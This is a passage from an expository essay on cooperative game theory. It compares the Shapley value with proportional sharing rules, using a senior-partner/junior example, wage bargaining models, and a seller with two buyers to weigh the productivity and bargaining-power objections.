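This answers the credibility problem better than the balance of threats does, because no player ever has to do something that hurts herself. But the equality in the result comes from giving every player the same chance to propose. With just the senior and one junior, if those chances are unequal, the same derivation gives each player their stand-alone worth plus a share of the surplus equal to their chance of proposing. If the senior made three proposals out of four, she would get 80 + 45 = 125 instead of 110. Someone who thinks that a senior partner should, or would,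 have more say in the talks will not accept the procedure as evidence that the two should gain equally.

The procedure and the equal-gains principle also give different results when utility is not transferable. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that their procedure then leads to the consistent value, which Maschler and Owen had introduced. When only the whole group can gain anything, this is Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains. Suppose two players can divide 3 units of benefit, but each unit that player 1 gives up is worth only a third of a unit to player 2. Nash's solution gives player 1 a gain of 1.5 and player 2 a gain of 0.5, while Myerson's rule with equal weights gives both 0.75. Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that, within a certain class of variations on their procedure, any that yields the Shapley value with transferable utility yields the consistent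 value without it. So at least within that class, bargaining supports equal gains only when players can freely transfer money or something like it.

Other procedures also lead to the Shapley value. In a model by the economist Faruk Gul, players meet in pairs and one buys out the other's resources. McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, studied a closely related game that can be solved by reasoning backwards from the end. The condition Gul used did not guarantee an equilibrium with Shapley payoffs in their version, so they replaced it with a related one, "no positive value-externalities". Without it, a player may benefit when two others make a deal, and so have a reason to hold out and let them go first.

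### A firm that bargains with its workers one by one

Wage bargaining is a more concrete test than these procedures. In 1996, Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel published a model in which a firm negotiates separately with each of its workers. They showed that a stable set of wages in this model coincides with the Shapley value, so the firm and each worker gain the same amount from each other. They also set out a bargaining game that was meant to produce these wages. Economists have since used the result widely in models of labour markets where firms and workers take time to find each other.

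In the game, the workers stand in a queue. The firm and the first worker take turns making offers, with a small chance after each rejection that the talks break down. If they agree, the firm moves on to the next worker. If the talks break down, that worker leaves, all earlier agreements lapse, and the firm starts again with the remaining workers.

Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018) found in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* that Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining game does not produce the Shapley value. The original proof assumed that the firm and the worker split the gains equally in every negotiation, but they do so only in the last one. An extra unit of pay for the last worker costs the firm a full unit, but an extra unit for an earlier worker costs it less, because it leaves less to share with later workers and so lowers their wages. Earlier workers can use this to negotiate higher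 pay.

The partnership game shows the size of the effect, with the senior as the firm and the juniors as its workers. In the model, each additional worker adds less than the one before. Here both add 80, but the calculation works the same way. With one junior left, the senior gets 110 and the junior gets 50. Suppose both juniors are present and the first has agreed to a wage of w.

- If the second junior's talks break down, he gets 20 and the senior gets 110. There is 240 − w to share, so the gain from agreeing is 110 − w. They split it, and his wage is 20 + (110 − w)/2 = 75 − w/2.
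- The senior is therefore left with 240 − w − (75 − w/2) = 165 − w/2, so each unit she gives the first junior costs her only half a unit.
- Since a unit is cheap for the senior to give, the first junior ends up gaining twice as much as she does. He gets 65, which is 45 more than he could earn alone, and she gets 132.5, which is 22.5 more than she would have without him.
- The second junior gets 42.5, also a gain of 22.5.

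Two identical juniors earn 65 and 42.5 because of their places in the queue, whereas the Shapley value gives them 50 each. The first junior and the senior gain different amounts from each other.

Brügemann and colleagues offered a replacement, the Rolodex game, named after the rotating file for business contacts. The only change is that a worker who rejects the firm's offer goes to the back of the queue, and the firm turns to the next worker. The first worker can no longer hold out for more, because rejecting the offer would make him the last worker, so the firm can offer him the last worker's wage. In the partnership game, the total gain is 240 − 20 − 20 − 110 = 90, and the senior and the two juniors get 30 of it each, which gives the Shapley payoffs of 140, 50 and 50. Brügemann and colleagues proved that this is the only equilibrium in which the players agree without delay. In a 2015 version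 of the paper, they advised applied economists who cite the Stole–Zwiebel game as a foundation for the Shapley value to cite the Rolodex game instead.

Stole and Zwiebel's account of stable wages still holds after the correction, and so does its link to the Shapley value. Brügemann and colleagues also report a result by de Fontenay and Gans (2014) that the payoffs in Stole and Zwiebel's game return to the Shapley value if each worker sees only his own negotiations and doesn't revise his beliefs about the other deals when the firm makes him an unexpected offer. An early worker then cannot push down the wages of later ones.

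The Rolodex game has a practical advantage over the more general procedures because each worker negotiates only his own wage. Brügemann and colleagues point out that, in a firm, Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure would have a worker proposing wages for his colleagues, and Gul's would have workers buying one another's labour and reselling it to the firm, or buying the firm itself. But a small, plausible change in the rules of the Rolodex game's queue makes the players' impacts on each other unequal, so the Shapley value is one possible outcome of realistic wage bargaining.

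### Fair pay when nobody can threaten

A defence based on threats has little force when the players have no outside options. *Fair Compensation* (Stovall, 2021) studies such a case. A firm knows how much each worker would produce at each of its tasks. It gives each worker one task so as to maximise total output, and then has to divide that output. Because the firm owns the production process, a worker's stand-alone worth is what he would produce as its only employee, not what he could earn elsewhere. He therefore cannot use it as a threat, and any case for equal impacts here has to rest on fairness.

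Stovall proves that three rules each follow from one principle of fairness, together with efficiency and symmetry:

- Equal division is the only such rule under which nobody's pay falls when every worker becomes at least as productive as before.
- The Shapley rule is the only one that satisfies balanced contributions, which he calls Balanced Impact.
- Paying each worker what he produces at his assigned task is the only rule that leaves a worker's pay unchanged when other workers leave and take their tasks with them.

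(If several assignments are equally good, the last rule pays each worker his average output over them.)

One of his motivating examples is a car dealership that has to assign salespeople to shifts. Suppose one person covers Saturday and another covers Tuesday. Ann would sell 4 cars on Saturday or 1 on Tuesday. Ben would sell 3 on Tuesday but none on Saturday, until some training allows him to sell 5 on Saturday. The best plan is the same before and after the training. Ann works on Saturday, Ben works on Tuesday, and together they sell 7 cars. (Swapping them after the training would bring in only 5 + 1 = 6.)

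| Rule | Ann's and Ben's pay before his training | Ann's and Ben's pay after his training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 3.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Own output | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |

After the training, Ann could sell 4 cars as the only employee and Ben could sell 5, but together they sell just 7, since only one of them can work on Saturday. At least one of them must therefore get less than they would as the only employee. Stovall shows that no efficient rule can guarantee that hiring never harms the existing staff. Under the Shapley rule, each reduces the other's share by 1. If they receive their own output instead, Ben's presence takes nothing from Ann, while Ann's presence reduces Ben's share by 2. This is perhaps the most attractive case for equal impacts, because neither is to blame for the clash and neither has any claim to the Saturday shift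 beyond the firm's convenience.

But the Shapley rule breaks the other two principles in the same example. Ben's training lowers Ann's pay from 4 to 3, although both do the same work as before and the firm sells the same number of cars. Stovall suggests this may be acceptable because one worker's improvement can make another less valuable to the firm. Here Ann has lost her monopoly on Saturdays, but she may reasonably reply that her sales have not changed. If Ann and the Saturday shift both disappeared, Ben's pay would also fall from 4 to 3, although he would still sell the same 3 cars on the same day.

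Paying people their own output avoids both of these results in the example, but it also has odd consequences. After the training, Ben is the better salesperson on both days but earns less than Ann. If he had started out selling 4 cars on Saturday and none on Tuesday, the firm would have given him Saturday and paid him 4. After the training, it would have moved him to Tuesday and cut his pay to 3. Under the Shapley rule, his pay would have risen from 2.5 to 4. Stovall shows more generally that the Shapley rule never cuts a worker's pay for becoming more productive, and always pays him between his worst and best possible output.

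The Shapley rule fails even a mild form of additivity here, although Shapley himself used additivity as an axiom. In one of Stovall's examples, two workers have the same best assignment in two separate problems, and the rule pays them 2.5 and 1.5 in the first and 1 each in the second. When their productivities are added together, it pays them 4 and 2 instead of 3.5 and 2.5. Working alone, the second worker would do a different task in each separate problem, but he can do only one in the combined problem, so his stand-alone worth there is less than the sum of his stand-alone worths in the separate problems.

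Balanced Impact is therefore one of several fairness principles that a firm might reasonably want, and an efficient firm that adopts it has to give up any of the others that single out a different rule. Stovall doesn't argue that firms should prefer it to the others. He repeats the usual criticism that a highly productive worker might naturally affect a colleague's pay more than the colleague affects hers.

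## The productivity objection and proportional rules

Suppose the senior partner works with only one junior. Equal impacts then give her 110 and him 50. The obvious alternative is to split their surplus of 60 in proportion to the 80 and 20 they earn alone. She then gets 80 + 48 = 128 and he gets 20 + 12 = 32, so both earn 60% more than they would alone. Under the equal split, her income rises by 37.5% and his by 150%.

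The argument for the proportional split is that whoever brings more to a joint project should get more out of it. Van den Brink, Levínský and Zelený (2007), in *The balanced solution for cooperative transferable utility games*, connect this idea with the equity theory of the sociologist George Homans and the economist Reinhard Selten. They point out that firms routinely apply it by paying shareholders in proportion to their investment.

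Their example is about costs. Two buyers need 2 and 3 units of a good that costs 10 per unit, or 8 per unit for an order of five. Separately they would pay 20 and 30, but together they pay only 40. It seems natural for both to pay the lower price, which comes to 16 and 24. Splitting the saving of 10 equally gives 15 and 25 instead. The smaller buyer then pays 7.50 per unit and the larger one about 8.33, although they ordered together.

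### Does productivity count already?

Defenders of the equal split reply that it already rewards the senior for her productivity. She earns 60 more than the junior when they work alone, and she gets 60 more in the firm. The surplus is split equally because neither could earn any of it without the other. Barry Nalebuff, who teaches negotiation at Yale, makes this argument in Next Big Idea Club's *Split the Pie*. Alice can get one slice without Bob, Bob can get two without Alice, and they get nine if they agree. Some people propose six for Bob and three for Alice. Nalebuff gives Bob five and Alice four, because the agreement creates six extra slices and Alice and Bob are equally essential to them.

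This argument works well for Alice and Bob, but it is harder to apply to the bulk purchase. The discount requires five units, all equally essential. If every unit counts as a separate player, each gets a fifth of the saving, and the buyers pay 16 and 24. The proportional split is then the equal split applied to units instead of buyers.

The same trick works for the partners. If four people who each earn 20 alone replace the senior, and the surplus of 60 arises only when all four and the junior take part, the five players are identical. Each therefore gets 12 of the surplus, and the four who replaced the senior get 48 between them. The dispute is therefore about whether equal treatment should apply to people or to units of what they bring.

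Counting players gives strange results when the boundaries between them are arbitrary. *Axiomatizations of the proportional Shapley value* (Besner, 2017) gives an example in which three districts of a city share the cost of a ring road with sections of 13, 12 and 11 kilometres. A kilometre costs 100 million, with a discount of 100 million on orders of at least 20 kilometres and 200 million on orders of at least 32. Under the Shapley value, the third district gets 66.7 million of the total saving of 200 million. If it splits into two districts with 5 and 6 kilometres of road, these get 83.3 million between them, and each of the other districts pays 8.3 million more, although the road and its price are the same. The proportional Shapley value, which extends the proportional split to more players, gives the third district 63.1 million whether or not it splits.

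The splitting argument, however, supports proportional sharing of road costs and bulk discounts much better than proportional sharing between colleagues. A city can redraw its districts, but a senior partner cannot split herself into four people, and a firm with four partners earning 20 each would be a different firm.

The choice of rule also depends on whether people can misstate what they could earn alone. Van den Brink, Levínský and Zelený (2020), in *The Shapley value, the Proper Shapley value, and sharing rules*, recommend equal sharing where players can freely manipulate their stand-alone worths, because these then carry no information, and proportional sharing where misstating them is impossible or costly. But splitting the surplus equally also rewards exaggeration. If the joint worth stays at 160, each extra unit that a partner claims to earn alone raises that partner's payoff by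 half a unit. Under the proportional split, the first extra unit raises the junior's payoff by about 1.28 and the senior's by about 0.32, so exaggeration is more tempting for the junior and less tempting for the senior. Only an equal split of the whole 160 would remove the temptation for both.

### Where zero lies

Proportional sharing has a deeper problem, which arises even when both partners are honest. Suppose each partner also owns a flat that brings in 100 a year, whether or not they work together. If they count the rent, their stand-alone worths are 180 and 120, and their joint worth is 360. The surplus is still 60, but the proportional split now gives the senior 36 and the junior 24, instead of 48 and 12. The equal split gives each of them 30 either way.

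The partners could also move the zero point in the other direction. If they count only income above a basic living cost of 20 each, their stand-alone worths are 60 and 0, and the proportional split gives the senior the whole surplus. Depending on how much income they count, the senior's share can be anything from just over half of the surplus to all of it.

Feldman (2002), in *A Dual Model of Cooperative Value*, reports that Hart and Mas-Colell declined to study proportional rules for this reason, and that Myerson, in his textbook, advises readers to be suspicious of any economic theory whose predictions depend on such choices. Feldman replies that bargainers do compare their positions, and that agreeing on a starting point is part of reaching a deal. He adds that equal gains also require an agreement, since the bargainers must agree on units for comparing their gains.

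The equal-gains rule requires a common unit, as Myerson conceded, but no common zero. The equal-percentage-gains rule requires an agreed zero but no common unit. Doubling all of one player's numbers leaves the percentages unchanged, but adding 100 to all of them changes the percentages.

Feldman is right that neither rule avoids comparisons between people. But players dividing money already have a common unit, while they may still disagree about the zero. Nothing in the partnership settles whether to count the rent. The bulk purchase has a more obvious zero, because a buyer who needs nothing pays nothing. This is another reason proportional sharing looks better for costs than for the income of colleagues.

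### Extending the proportional split to more players

With three or more players, groups larger than one player but smaller than the whole also have worths. The simplest extension ignores them and divides the worth of the whole group in proportion to the stand-alone worths. This gives the partners 160, 40 and 40. The senior would still get 160 if the juniors could earn 100 together without her, as long as the firm's total stayed at 240. Accountants have long used this rule to share costs, and Besner cites a 1988 study that found a strong preference for it over the Shapley value.

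Other rules take these groups into account. Besner (2019), in *Value dividends, the Harsanyi set and extensions, and the proportional Harsanyi payoff*, observes that most proportional rules agree for two players but that there is "absolutely no agreement" on how to extend them to more. Zou, van den Brink and Funaki (2020) list three rules that extend the proportional split for two players: the proportional Shapley value, the proportional value and the proper Shapley value.

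### The proportional Shapley value

The proportional Shapley value keeps the Harsanyi dividends but divides each one in proportion to the stand-alone worths of the group's members:

$$f_i(N)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(\{i\})}{\sum_{k\in S}v(\{k\})}\,\Delta(S).$$

In the partnership game, the senior gets 48 of the dividend of 60 she shares with each junior, and the junior gets 12. Her payoff is therefore 80 + 48 + 48 = 176, and each junior's is 32.

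The matching condition divides each impact by the stand-alone worth of the player who feels it:

$$\frac{f_i(N)-f_i(N\setminus j)}{v(\{i\})}=\frac{f_j(N)-f_j(N\setminus i)}{v(\{j\})}.$$

If a junior leaves, the senior's payoff falls from 176 to 128, a loss of 48. If the senior leaves, the junior's payoff falls from 32 to 20, a loss of 12. Each loss equals 60% of what that player could earn alone. The proof for the Shapley value also works here, because dividing a player's lost dividend shares by that player's stand-alone worth gives the same sum for both players. Béal and colleagues state that no other rule satisfies both this condition and efficiency.

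They also give a recursion in which a player's chance of arriving last is proportional to stand-alone worth instead of equal for everyone. That chance is 2/3 for the senior and 1/6 for each junior, so the senior's payoff is 2/3 × 200 + 1/6 × 128 + 1/6 × 128 = 176.

The recursion also has a bargaining interpretation. If the players' chances to propose in Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure are proportional to the stand-alone worths of the players still present, rather than equal, the same derivation leads to the proportional Shapley value. The senior would then make two out of three proposals on average. Whether it is reasonable for the senior to propose more often is the original dispute, applied to the bargaining procedure.

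The accounting researcher Jagdish Gangolly used this rule to share costs as early as 1981. Besner, and separately Béal and colleagues, later rediscovered it and worked out its general theory. It applies when all stand-alone worths are positive or all are negative. Béal and colleagues see a difficulty in the negative case, because the players who would do worst alone then get the largest shares of any gain. The bulk buyers would want this, since the buyer with the larger bill gets more of the saving. This division is much less attractive if the negative numbers are losses from a badly run business.

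The proportional Shapley value always gives identical players the same payoff, and in a convex game such as the partnership its payoffs lie in the core. In other games, it can harm a player who does well alone, because it gives that player a larger share of negative dividends. In an example from Béal and colleagues, three players earn 4, 4 and 1 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 12 together, players 2 and 3 earn 15, and all three earn 22, but players 1 and 3 would lose 5 together. The Shapley value pays 4, 14 and 4, which is in the core. The proportional Shapley value pays 2, 18 and 2, so player 1 would do better alone. Players 1 and 3 have a dividend of −10, and player 1 bears 8 of it because he earns four times as much alone as player 3.

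### Sharing a harvest by landholding

Béal and colleagues support the rule with an example based on a farming model that Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1967. Farmers pool their land and labor. The yield per hectare depends only on how many farmers work together, and the harvest is that yield times the group's land. Shapley and Shubik gave every farmer the same amount of land, so equal and proportional sharing give the same result, but Béal and colleagues let the holdings differ.

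The senior and one junior fit this model exactly. Suppose one farmer owns 8 hectares and the other owns 2, and the yield is 10 per hectare when they farm separately and 16 when they farm together. They harvest 80 and 20 alone and 160 together. Splitting the 160 in proportion to land gives them 128 and 32, so each gets 16 per hectare.

The same holds for any number of farmers. A group's dividend is its total land multiplied by a number that depends only on how many members it has. Dividing the dividend in proportion to land therefore gives every member the same amount per hectare. Adding up the dividends also gives every farmer the same total per hectare, so a farmer who owns a tenth of the land gets a tenth of the harvest. The Shapley value of this economy has a much more complicated formula.

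A weighted Shapley value with the landholdings as fixed weights would give the same payoffs, but its weights would be out of date as soon as one farmer sold a field to another. The proportional Shapley value adjusts to the sale because it takes its weights from the game.

The result isn't obviously fair. When the two farmers cooperate, the yield rises by 6 per hectare. The proportional rule lets each farmer keep the harvest from their own land, so the large farmer gains 48 from the small farmer's help and the small farmer gains 12 from the large farmer's, with no payment between them. Equal gains would require the large farmer to pay the small one 18. Anyone who thinks the gain comes from the land will prefer the proportional rule, and anyone who thinks it comes from the two farmers' work will prefer equal gains.

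### Equal ratios: the proportional value

The mathematician Michael Ortmann took a different route. In Ortmann (2000), in *The proportional value for positive cooperative games*, the condition replaces the differences in balanced contributions with ratios:

$$\frac{f_i(N)}{f_i(N\setminus j)}=\frac{f_j(N)}{f_j(N\setminus i)}.$$

The proportional version of balanced contributions requires any two players to lose the same percentage of their payoffs if the other leaves. Ortmann proved that only one efficient value satisfies this condition and called it the proportional value. Feldman had derived the same value in a 1999 manuscript.

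The proof follows the one for balanced contributions, with division in place of subtraction. There is again a potential P, which now equals 1 when there are no players, and player i's payoff is P(N)/P(N∖i). Since the payoffs must add up to v(N),

$$P(N)=\frac{v(N)}{\sum_{i\in N}1/P(N\setminus i)}.$$

In the partnership game, the senior alone has a potential of 80, and each junior alone has 20. The senior and one junior together have 160/(1/20 + 1/80) = 2,560, and the two juniors have 40/(1/20 + 1/20) = 400. The whole firm has 240/(1/400 + 2/2,560), which is about 73,143. The senior's payoff is 73,143/400 = 182.9, and each junior's is 73,143/2,560 = 28.6. If a junior leaves, the senior's payoff falls to 128, and if the senior leaves, that junior's payoff falls to 20, a loss of 30% in both cases.

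Because the formula divides by the potentials of smaller groups, every group must have a positive worth, not just every single player.

Feldman supports the rule with a version of Hart and Mas-Colell's bargaining procedure in which each player's chance to propose is proportional to that player's expected payoff. With one junior, the senior expects 128 out of 160, so she makes 80% of the proposals and gets 80% of the surplus. In the whole firm, she makes about 76% of the proposals. Feldman presents this as a simple model in which bargaining power comes from the game itself. The model is also circular, since the senior proposes more often because she expects more, and expects more because she proposes more often. This is mathematically consistent, but it does little to explain to a junior why the senior should propose more often.

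Feldman also compares the two values in a market with one large producer and many small ones. The small producers own equal parts of a resource that becomes more productive when combined with the large producer's resource. With constant returns to scale, as the number of small producers grows without limit, the large producer's share of the gain from cooperation approaches half under the Shapley value and all of it under the proportional value. Feldman finds the proportional result more plausible, because a single small producer among thousands should have to accept whatever price is offered. But this argument depends on how well each side could do without the other, and productivity is only one part of that.

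### Weights that equal the payoffs: the proper Shapley value

If stand-alone worths measure the players' strength badly, their payoffs might measure it better. The mathematicians Nikolai Vorob'ev and Andrei Liapounov proposed in 1998 to divide every dividend in proportion to the final payoffs of the group's members. The payoffs x then appear on both sides of the equation:

$$x_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{x_i}{\sum_{k\in S}x_k}\,\Delta(S).$$

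A solution with no negative payoffs is a proper Shapley value. In 2007, van den Brink and colleagues described a way to look for one. One starts with equal weights, calculates the payoffs, uses these as the new weights, and repeats. In the partnership game, equal weights give the Shapley payoffs of 140 for the senior and 50 for each junior. Dividing the surpluses in the ratio 140 to 50 gives 168.4 and 35.8. The next rounds give 179.0 and 30.5, then 182.5 and 28.7, and the changes keep getting smaller.

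The limit can be found directly. Let y be a junior's payoff, so that the senior gets 240 − 2y and the two together get 240 − y. The junior gets 20 plus his share of the surplus of 60:

$$y=20+60\cdot\frac{y}{240-y},\qquad\text{so}\qquad y^2-200y+4800=0.$$

The solution that leaves the senior a positive payoff is y = 100 − √5200, or about 27.9, and she gets 184.2.

With two players, the rule splits the total in proportion to their stand-alone worths. Each player's payoff is their stand-alone worth plus a share of the surplus. If the surplus shares are in the same ratio as the payoffs, the stand-alone worths must be in that ratio too.

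A version of balanced contributions, with equal percentage losses, also holds here if the remaining players keep their weights from the whole firm. If a junior leaves, the senior gets 132.1, a loss of 28.3%, and if she leaves, the junior also loses 28.3%. When a junior leaves, however, the rule itself would calculate new weights for the smaller firm and pay the senior only 128, a loss of 30.5%. The equality therefore does not hold between the payoffs that the rule assigns before and after a departure, which is what Myerson's condition compares.

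| Rule | Senior with one junior | Senior in the whole firm | Each junior in the whole firm | What the senior and a junior lose by parting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 110 | 140 | 50 | 30 each |
| Proportional Shapley value | 128 | 176 | 32 | 60% of stand-alone worth each |
| Proportional value | 128 | 182.9 | 28.6 | 30% of payoff each |
| Proper Shapley value | 128 | 184.2 | 27.9 | 28.3% of payoff each, with weights unchanged |

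The three proportional rules differ in the whole firm because the senior gains from two juniors, while each junior gains only from her. The proportional Shapley value always gives her four times a junior's weight. Under the other two rules, her gains from one junior strengthen her position with the other junior, so she receives more than six times a junior's payoff.

The Shapley value and the proportional Shapley value pay a junior the same whether or not the other junior is there. But under the proportional value, hiring a second junior cuts the first one's pay from 32 to 28.6, and under the proper Shapley value it falls to 27.9. The first junior could fairly object that he has done nothing to deserve the cut.

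### What proportional rules give up

All three rules violate additivity, as the example with the flats shows. Counting the rent is equivalent to adding a second game in which the partners earn 100 each and have no surplus. The senior would get 128 + 100 = 228 from the two games separately, but she gets 180 + 36 = 216 from the combined game. When a rule divides a surplus in proportion to stand-alone worths, changing those worths can change the division, which is why the rules both depend on the zero point and violate additivity.

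The failure matters even to people who find additivity unconvincing as an axiom. Van den Brink and colleagues construct two games for the same three players, in which the proportional Shapley value pays everyone 9:

- In the first game, the players earn 3, 9 and 3 alone, and players 1 and 3 have a surplus of 12 together.
- In the second, they earn 3, 3 and 9 alone, and players 1 and 2 have a surplus of 12 together.

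Now suppose a coin toss will decide which game they play. If they apply the rule after the toss, each player gets 9 whichever game is chosen. If they apply it before the toss, to the average of the two games, player 1 gets 7 and the others get 10 each. The timing changes the payoffs even though no player faces any risk. By contrast, under both the Shapley value and the proper Shapley value, a payoff division that solves both games also solves their average.

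Béal and colleagues found that the proportional Shapley value satisfies a weaker form of additivity, which covers only games whose stand-alone worths are in the same proportions. They also showed that it fails Hart and Mas-Colell's consistency condition. Under that condition, if one player accepts her payoff and leaves the talks, but remains available to work with any group of the others for what the rule would pay her in that group, applying the rule again to the others' reduced game should not change their payoffs.

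In their example, three players earn 1, 2 and 3 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 9 together, players 1 and 3 earn 4, players 2 and 3 earn 5, and all three earn 18. The proportional Shapley value pays them 4, 8 and 6. If player 2 leaves with 8, players 1 and 3 have 10 to share. In this reduced game, each counts as earning alone whatever is left from working with player 2 after player 2 takes its share under the rule. That is 3 for both, although player 1 originally earned a third as much alone as player 3, so the rule now gives them 5 each instead of 4 and 6.

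The proportional value passes this test. It gives the players 4.5, 9 and 4.5 in the same game, and if player 2 leaves, players 1 and 3 have 9 to share and get 4.5 each. Ortmann proved that it is the only value that is both consistent in this sense and proportional for two players. This is the best argument for choosing it over the proportional Shapley value, although its consistency comes with the strange cut in the first junior's pay.

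Béal and colleagues also weakened consistency, to make the Shapley value and the proportional Shapley value easier to compare. Where stand-alone worths are all positive or all negative, both values satisfy the same four conditions:

- efficiency;
- the weak form of additivity;
- the weak form of consistency;
- a condition that nobody's payoff changes when a player who adds only their stand-alone worth to every group leaves.

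The four conditions leave only the Shapley value if two players split their surplus equally, and only the proportional Shapley value if they split it proportionally. For someone who accepts the four conditions, the choice between these rules therefore depends only on how the senior and one junior should split their surplus.

### Players who earn nothing alone

The proportional split is hardest to defend when someone has no stand-alone worth. Suppose a trainee earns nothing alone but doubles the senior's income from 80 to 160. An equal split of the surplus would give the trainee 40, but the proportional split gives the trainee nothing, because the senior has all of the stand-alone income. Feldman shows that the proportional value behaves the same way in larger games. As the worths of some players and of the groups they can form among themselves shrink to zero, those players' payoffs also shrink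 to zero, even if they add a great deal to the firm.

The proportional Shapley value divides gains in proportion to what players can earn alone, so it is undefined when everyone's stand-alone worth is zero, as in the market game. Giving the players tiny stand-alone worths makes it defined, but the division of a gain of 1 then depends almost entirely on differences of a few thousandths in those worths. If the seller and each buyer can earn 0.001 alone, the seller gets about 0.67, close to her Shapley payoff. If she can earn 0.004 instead, she gets about 0.93. If she can earn 0.001 and the buyers 0.004 each, she gets about 0.29.

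The proper Shapley value does not need positive stand-alone worths. Van den Brink and colleagues proved in 2007 that at least one exists whenever adding a member never lowers a group's worth. In a 2020 paper, they mention queuing problems, in which jobs with different waiting costs share one machine, as a case where this matters. Every job in these problems has a stand-alone worth of zero. But a game may have several proper Shapley values. For the seller and one buyer, any division of the gain is a proper Shapley value, because using it as the weights gives the same division.

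With two buyers, the equations have exactly two solutions. In one, the seller gets 1 and the buyers get nothing, as in the core. In the other, the seller gets nothing and each buyer gets 1/2, although neither buyer could gain anything without her.

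## The bargaining-position objection

The seller and the two buyers in the market game all earn nothing alone, so none of them can claim a larger share for being more productive. But the seller has a much stronger position, because no sale can happen without her and losing buyer 3 doesn't reduce the value of a sale. Balanced contributions still requires her to lose as much if buyer 3 leaves as he loses if she leaves. Each loses 1/6, and the seller's share is 2/3.

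The core gives her the whole gain, because she and either buyer can create it without the other buyer. Bidding leads to the same result. If she is about to sell to buyer 2 for 2/3, buyer 3 would rather offer 0.7 than get nothing, and the offers rise until the price reaches 1.

The Shapley payoffs can also be read as the result of a price. *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox* (Wiese, 2012) suggests this reading for a market with four buyers, and it works for two as well. The seller charges 2/3, and each buyer has an even chance of buying, so each expects 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The buyer who misses out would have paid more, and it is hard to see what stops him from offering it.

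### Does the seller's position count already?

Defenders of equal impacts can reply that the seller's position shows in her pay, which is four times a buyer's. With one buyer, she gets 1/2, and the buyer would lose 1/2 if she left. With two buyers, her stronger position raises her pay to 2/3, which leaves each buyer with only 1/6 to lose.

This reply explains how equal impacts can coexist with unequal positions, but not why the price stops at 2/3. At a price of 0.8, a buyer would expect 0.1 and lose that if the seller left, while the seller would lose 0.3 if the buyer left and the price fell back to 1/2. Only a price of 2/3 makes the losses equal, so the reply assumes the condition it is meant to defend.

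A better reply considers the two buyers together. Balanced contributions compares players one pair at a time, but the impacts are unequal when the buyers are treated as a group. If both buyers left, the seller would lose 2/3, whereas if she left, they would lose only 1/3 between them. The core reflects that the buyers can earn nothing without her, but not that together they can stop her from earning anything.

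Rosenmüller and Sudhölter (2002), in *Formation of Cartels in Glove Markets and the Modiclus*, compare this to a trade union. A union doesn't usually argue that its members could produce a great deal without the employer. It threatens a strike, and then the employer can't produce either. They measure this preventive power with the dual game, in which the worth of a group is what everyone would lose if the group refused to take part:

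$$v^*(S)=v(N)-v(N\setminus S).$$

In the dual of the market game, the seller alone is worth 1, the two buyers together are also worth 1, and a single buyer is worth 0. The Shapley value is the same in a game and in its dual, because reversing an order of arrival turns each player's marginal contribution in one game into that player's marginal contribution in the other. The Shapley value therefore gives the power to prevent a surplus as much weight as the power to produce one. A buyer's 1/6 is the chance that, in a random order of arrival, he comes after the other buyer and before the seller, and so completes the coalition that can block the trade.

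Suppose the buyers commit to acting as one. The seller and the cartel then bargain over a gain of 1, and an equal split gives the seller 1/2 and each buyer 1/4, which is more than the 1/6 each buyer gets separately. But buyer 2 could secretly offer the seller 0.6 and keep 0.4, which would be better for both of them, so the cartel needs a contract that a court will enforce. Rosenmüller and Sudhölter assume that such contracts are legal, and mention that Switzerland once tolerated cartels in some industries. Where buyers can't bind themselves, the core allocation is more plausible.

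The objection applies mainly to small markets, because the Shapley value approaches the core as the market grows. In a market made up of copies of the market game, there are twice as many buyers as sellers and each seller has one item. A seller's Shapley payoff is 0.67 with one seller, 0.73 with two, 0.82 with five and about 0.98 with a hundred. In a large market, the players who have already arrived nearly always include more buyers than sellers, so an additional buyer adds nothing and an additional seller adds 1.

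This convergence undermines the reply about blockades, however. Two hundred buyers acting together can still stop every sale by a hundred sellers, but the Shapley value gives them almost nothing. Rosenmüller and Sudhölter criticise it for this reason. They prefer the modiclus, a rule that takes account of both what groups can achieve and what they can prevent, and often gives the two sides of such a market equal shares. The example is a problem for anyone who defends the buyers' 1/6 as a reward for their joint power to block the sale, because buyers in a large market keep that power but lose almost all of the reward.

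### Power that is always mutual

People sometimes settle who has the upper hand by asking "where would you be without me?" Wiese bases a definition of power on this question. Person 1 has power over person 2 if 1 would lose less from 2's withdrawal than 2 would lose from 1's. If the players receive their Shapley payoffs, no player has power over another in this sense, because balanced contributions makes the two losses equal for every pair in every game. Wiese reports the same symmetry in his earlier examples of emotional dependence and armed robbery.

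He connects the result with a theory by the sociologist Richard Emerson rather than concluding that monopolists and robbers have no power. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), Emerson argued that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks if B can get it elsewhere.

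Emerson thought that unequal relationships are unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for relief. The weaker side has four ways to restore the balance:

- It can come to want less of what the stronger side offers.
- It can find other sources.
- It can make the relationship more valuable to the stronger side, for example by giving that side status.
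- It can join with others, so that the stronger side loses its alternatives.

A cartel of buyers is an example of joining with others. Wiese sees the high price in a glove market as an example of wanting less, since a buyer who pays 4/5 gains little from the trade and so depends less on the seller. He also uses Emerson's example of two children who play together. If the first child finds another playmate, the second has to agree more often to play the first child's favourite game, until they depend on each other equally again.

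Wiese disagrees with Emerson about alternatives, arguing that everyone wants more of them for themselves and fewer for the other side, whether or not the relationship is balanced. A firm whose customers already depend on it may still merge with its rivals, which makes the imbalance worse. Emerson also described a tendency whose course depends on the circumstances, while balanced contributions requires exact equality in every game.

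According to Wiese, any claim that one person has power over another rests on a value judgement. He starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Every voluntary exchange meets this definition in both directions. When someone buys a service, for example, the buyer gets the seller to provide it and the seller gets the buyer to pay. People usually speak of power only when they think the price is too low or too high, which requires an idea of a normal or fair price.

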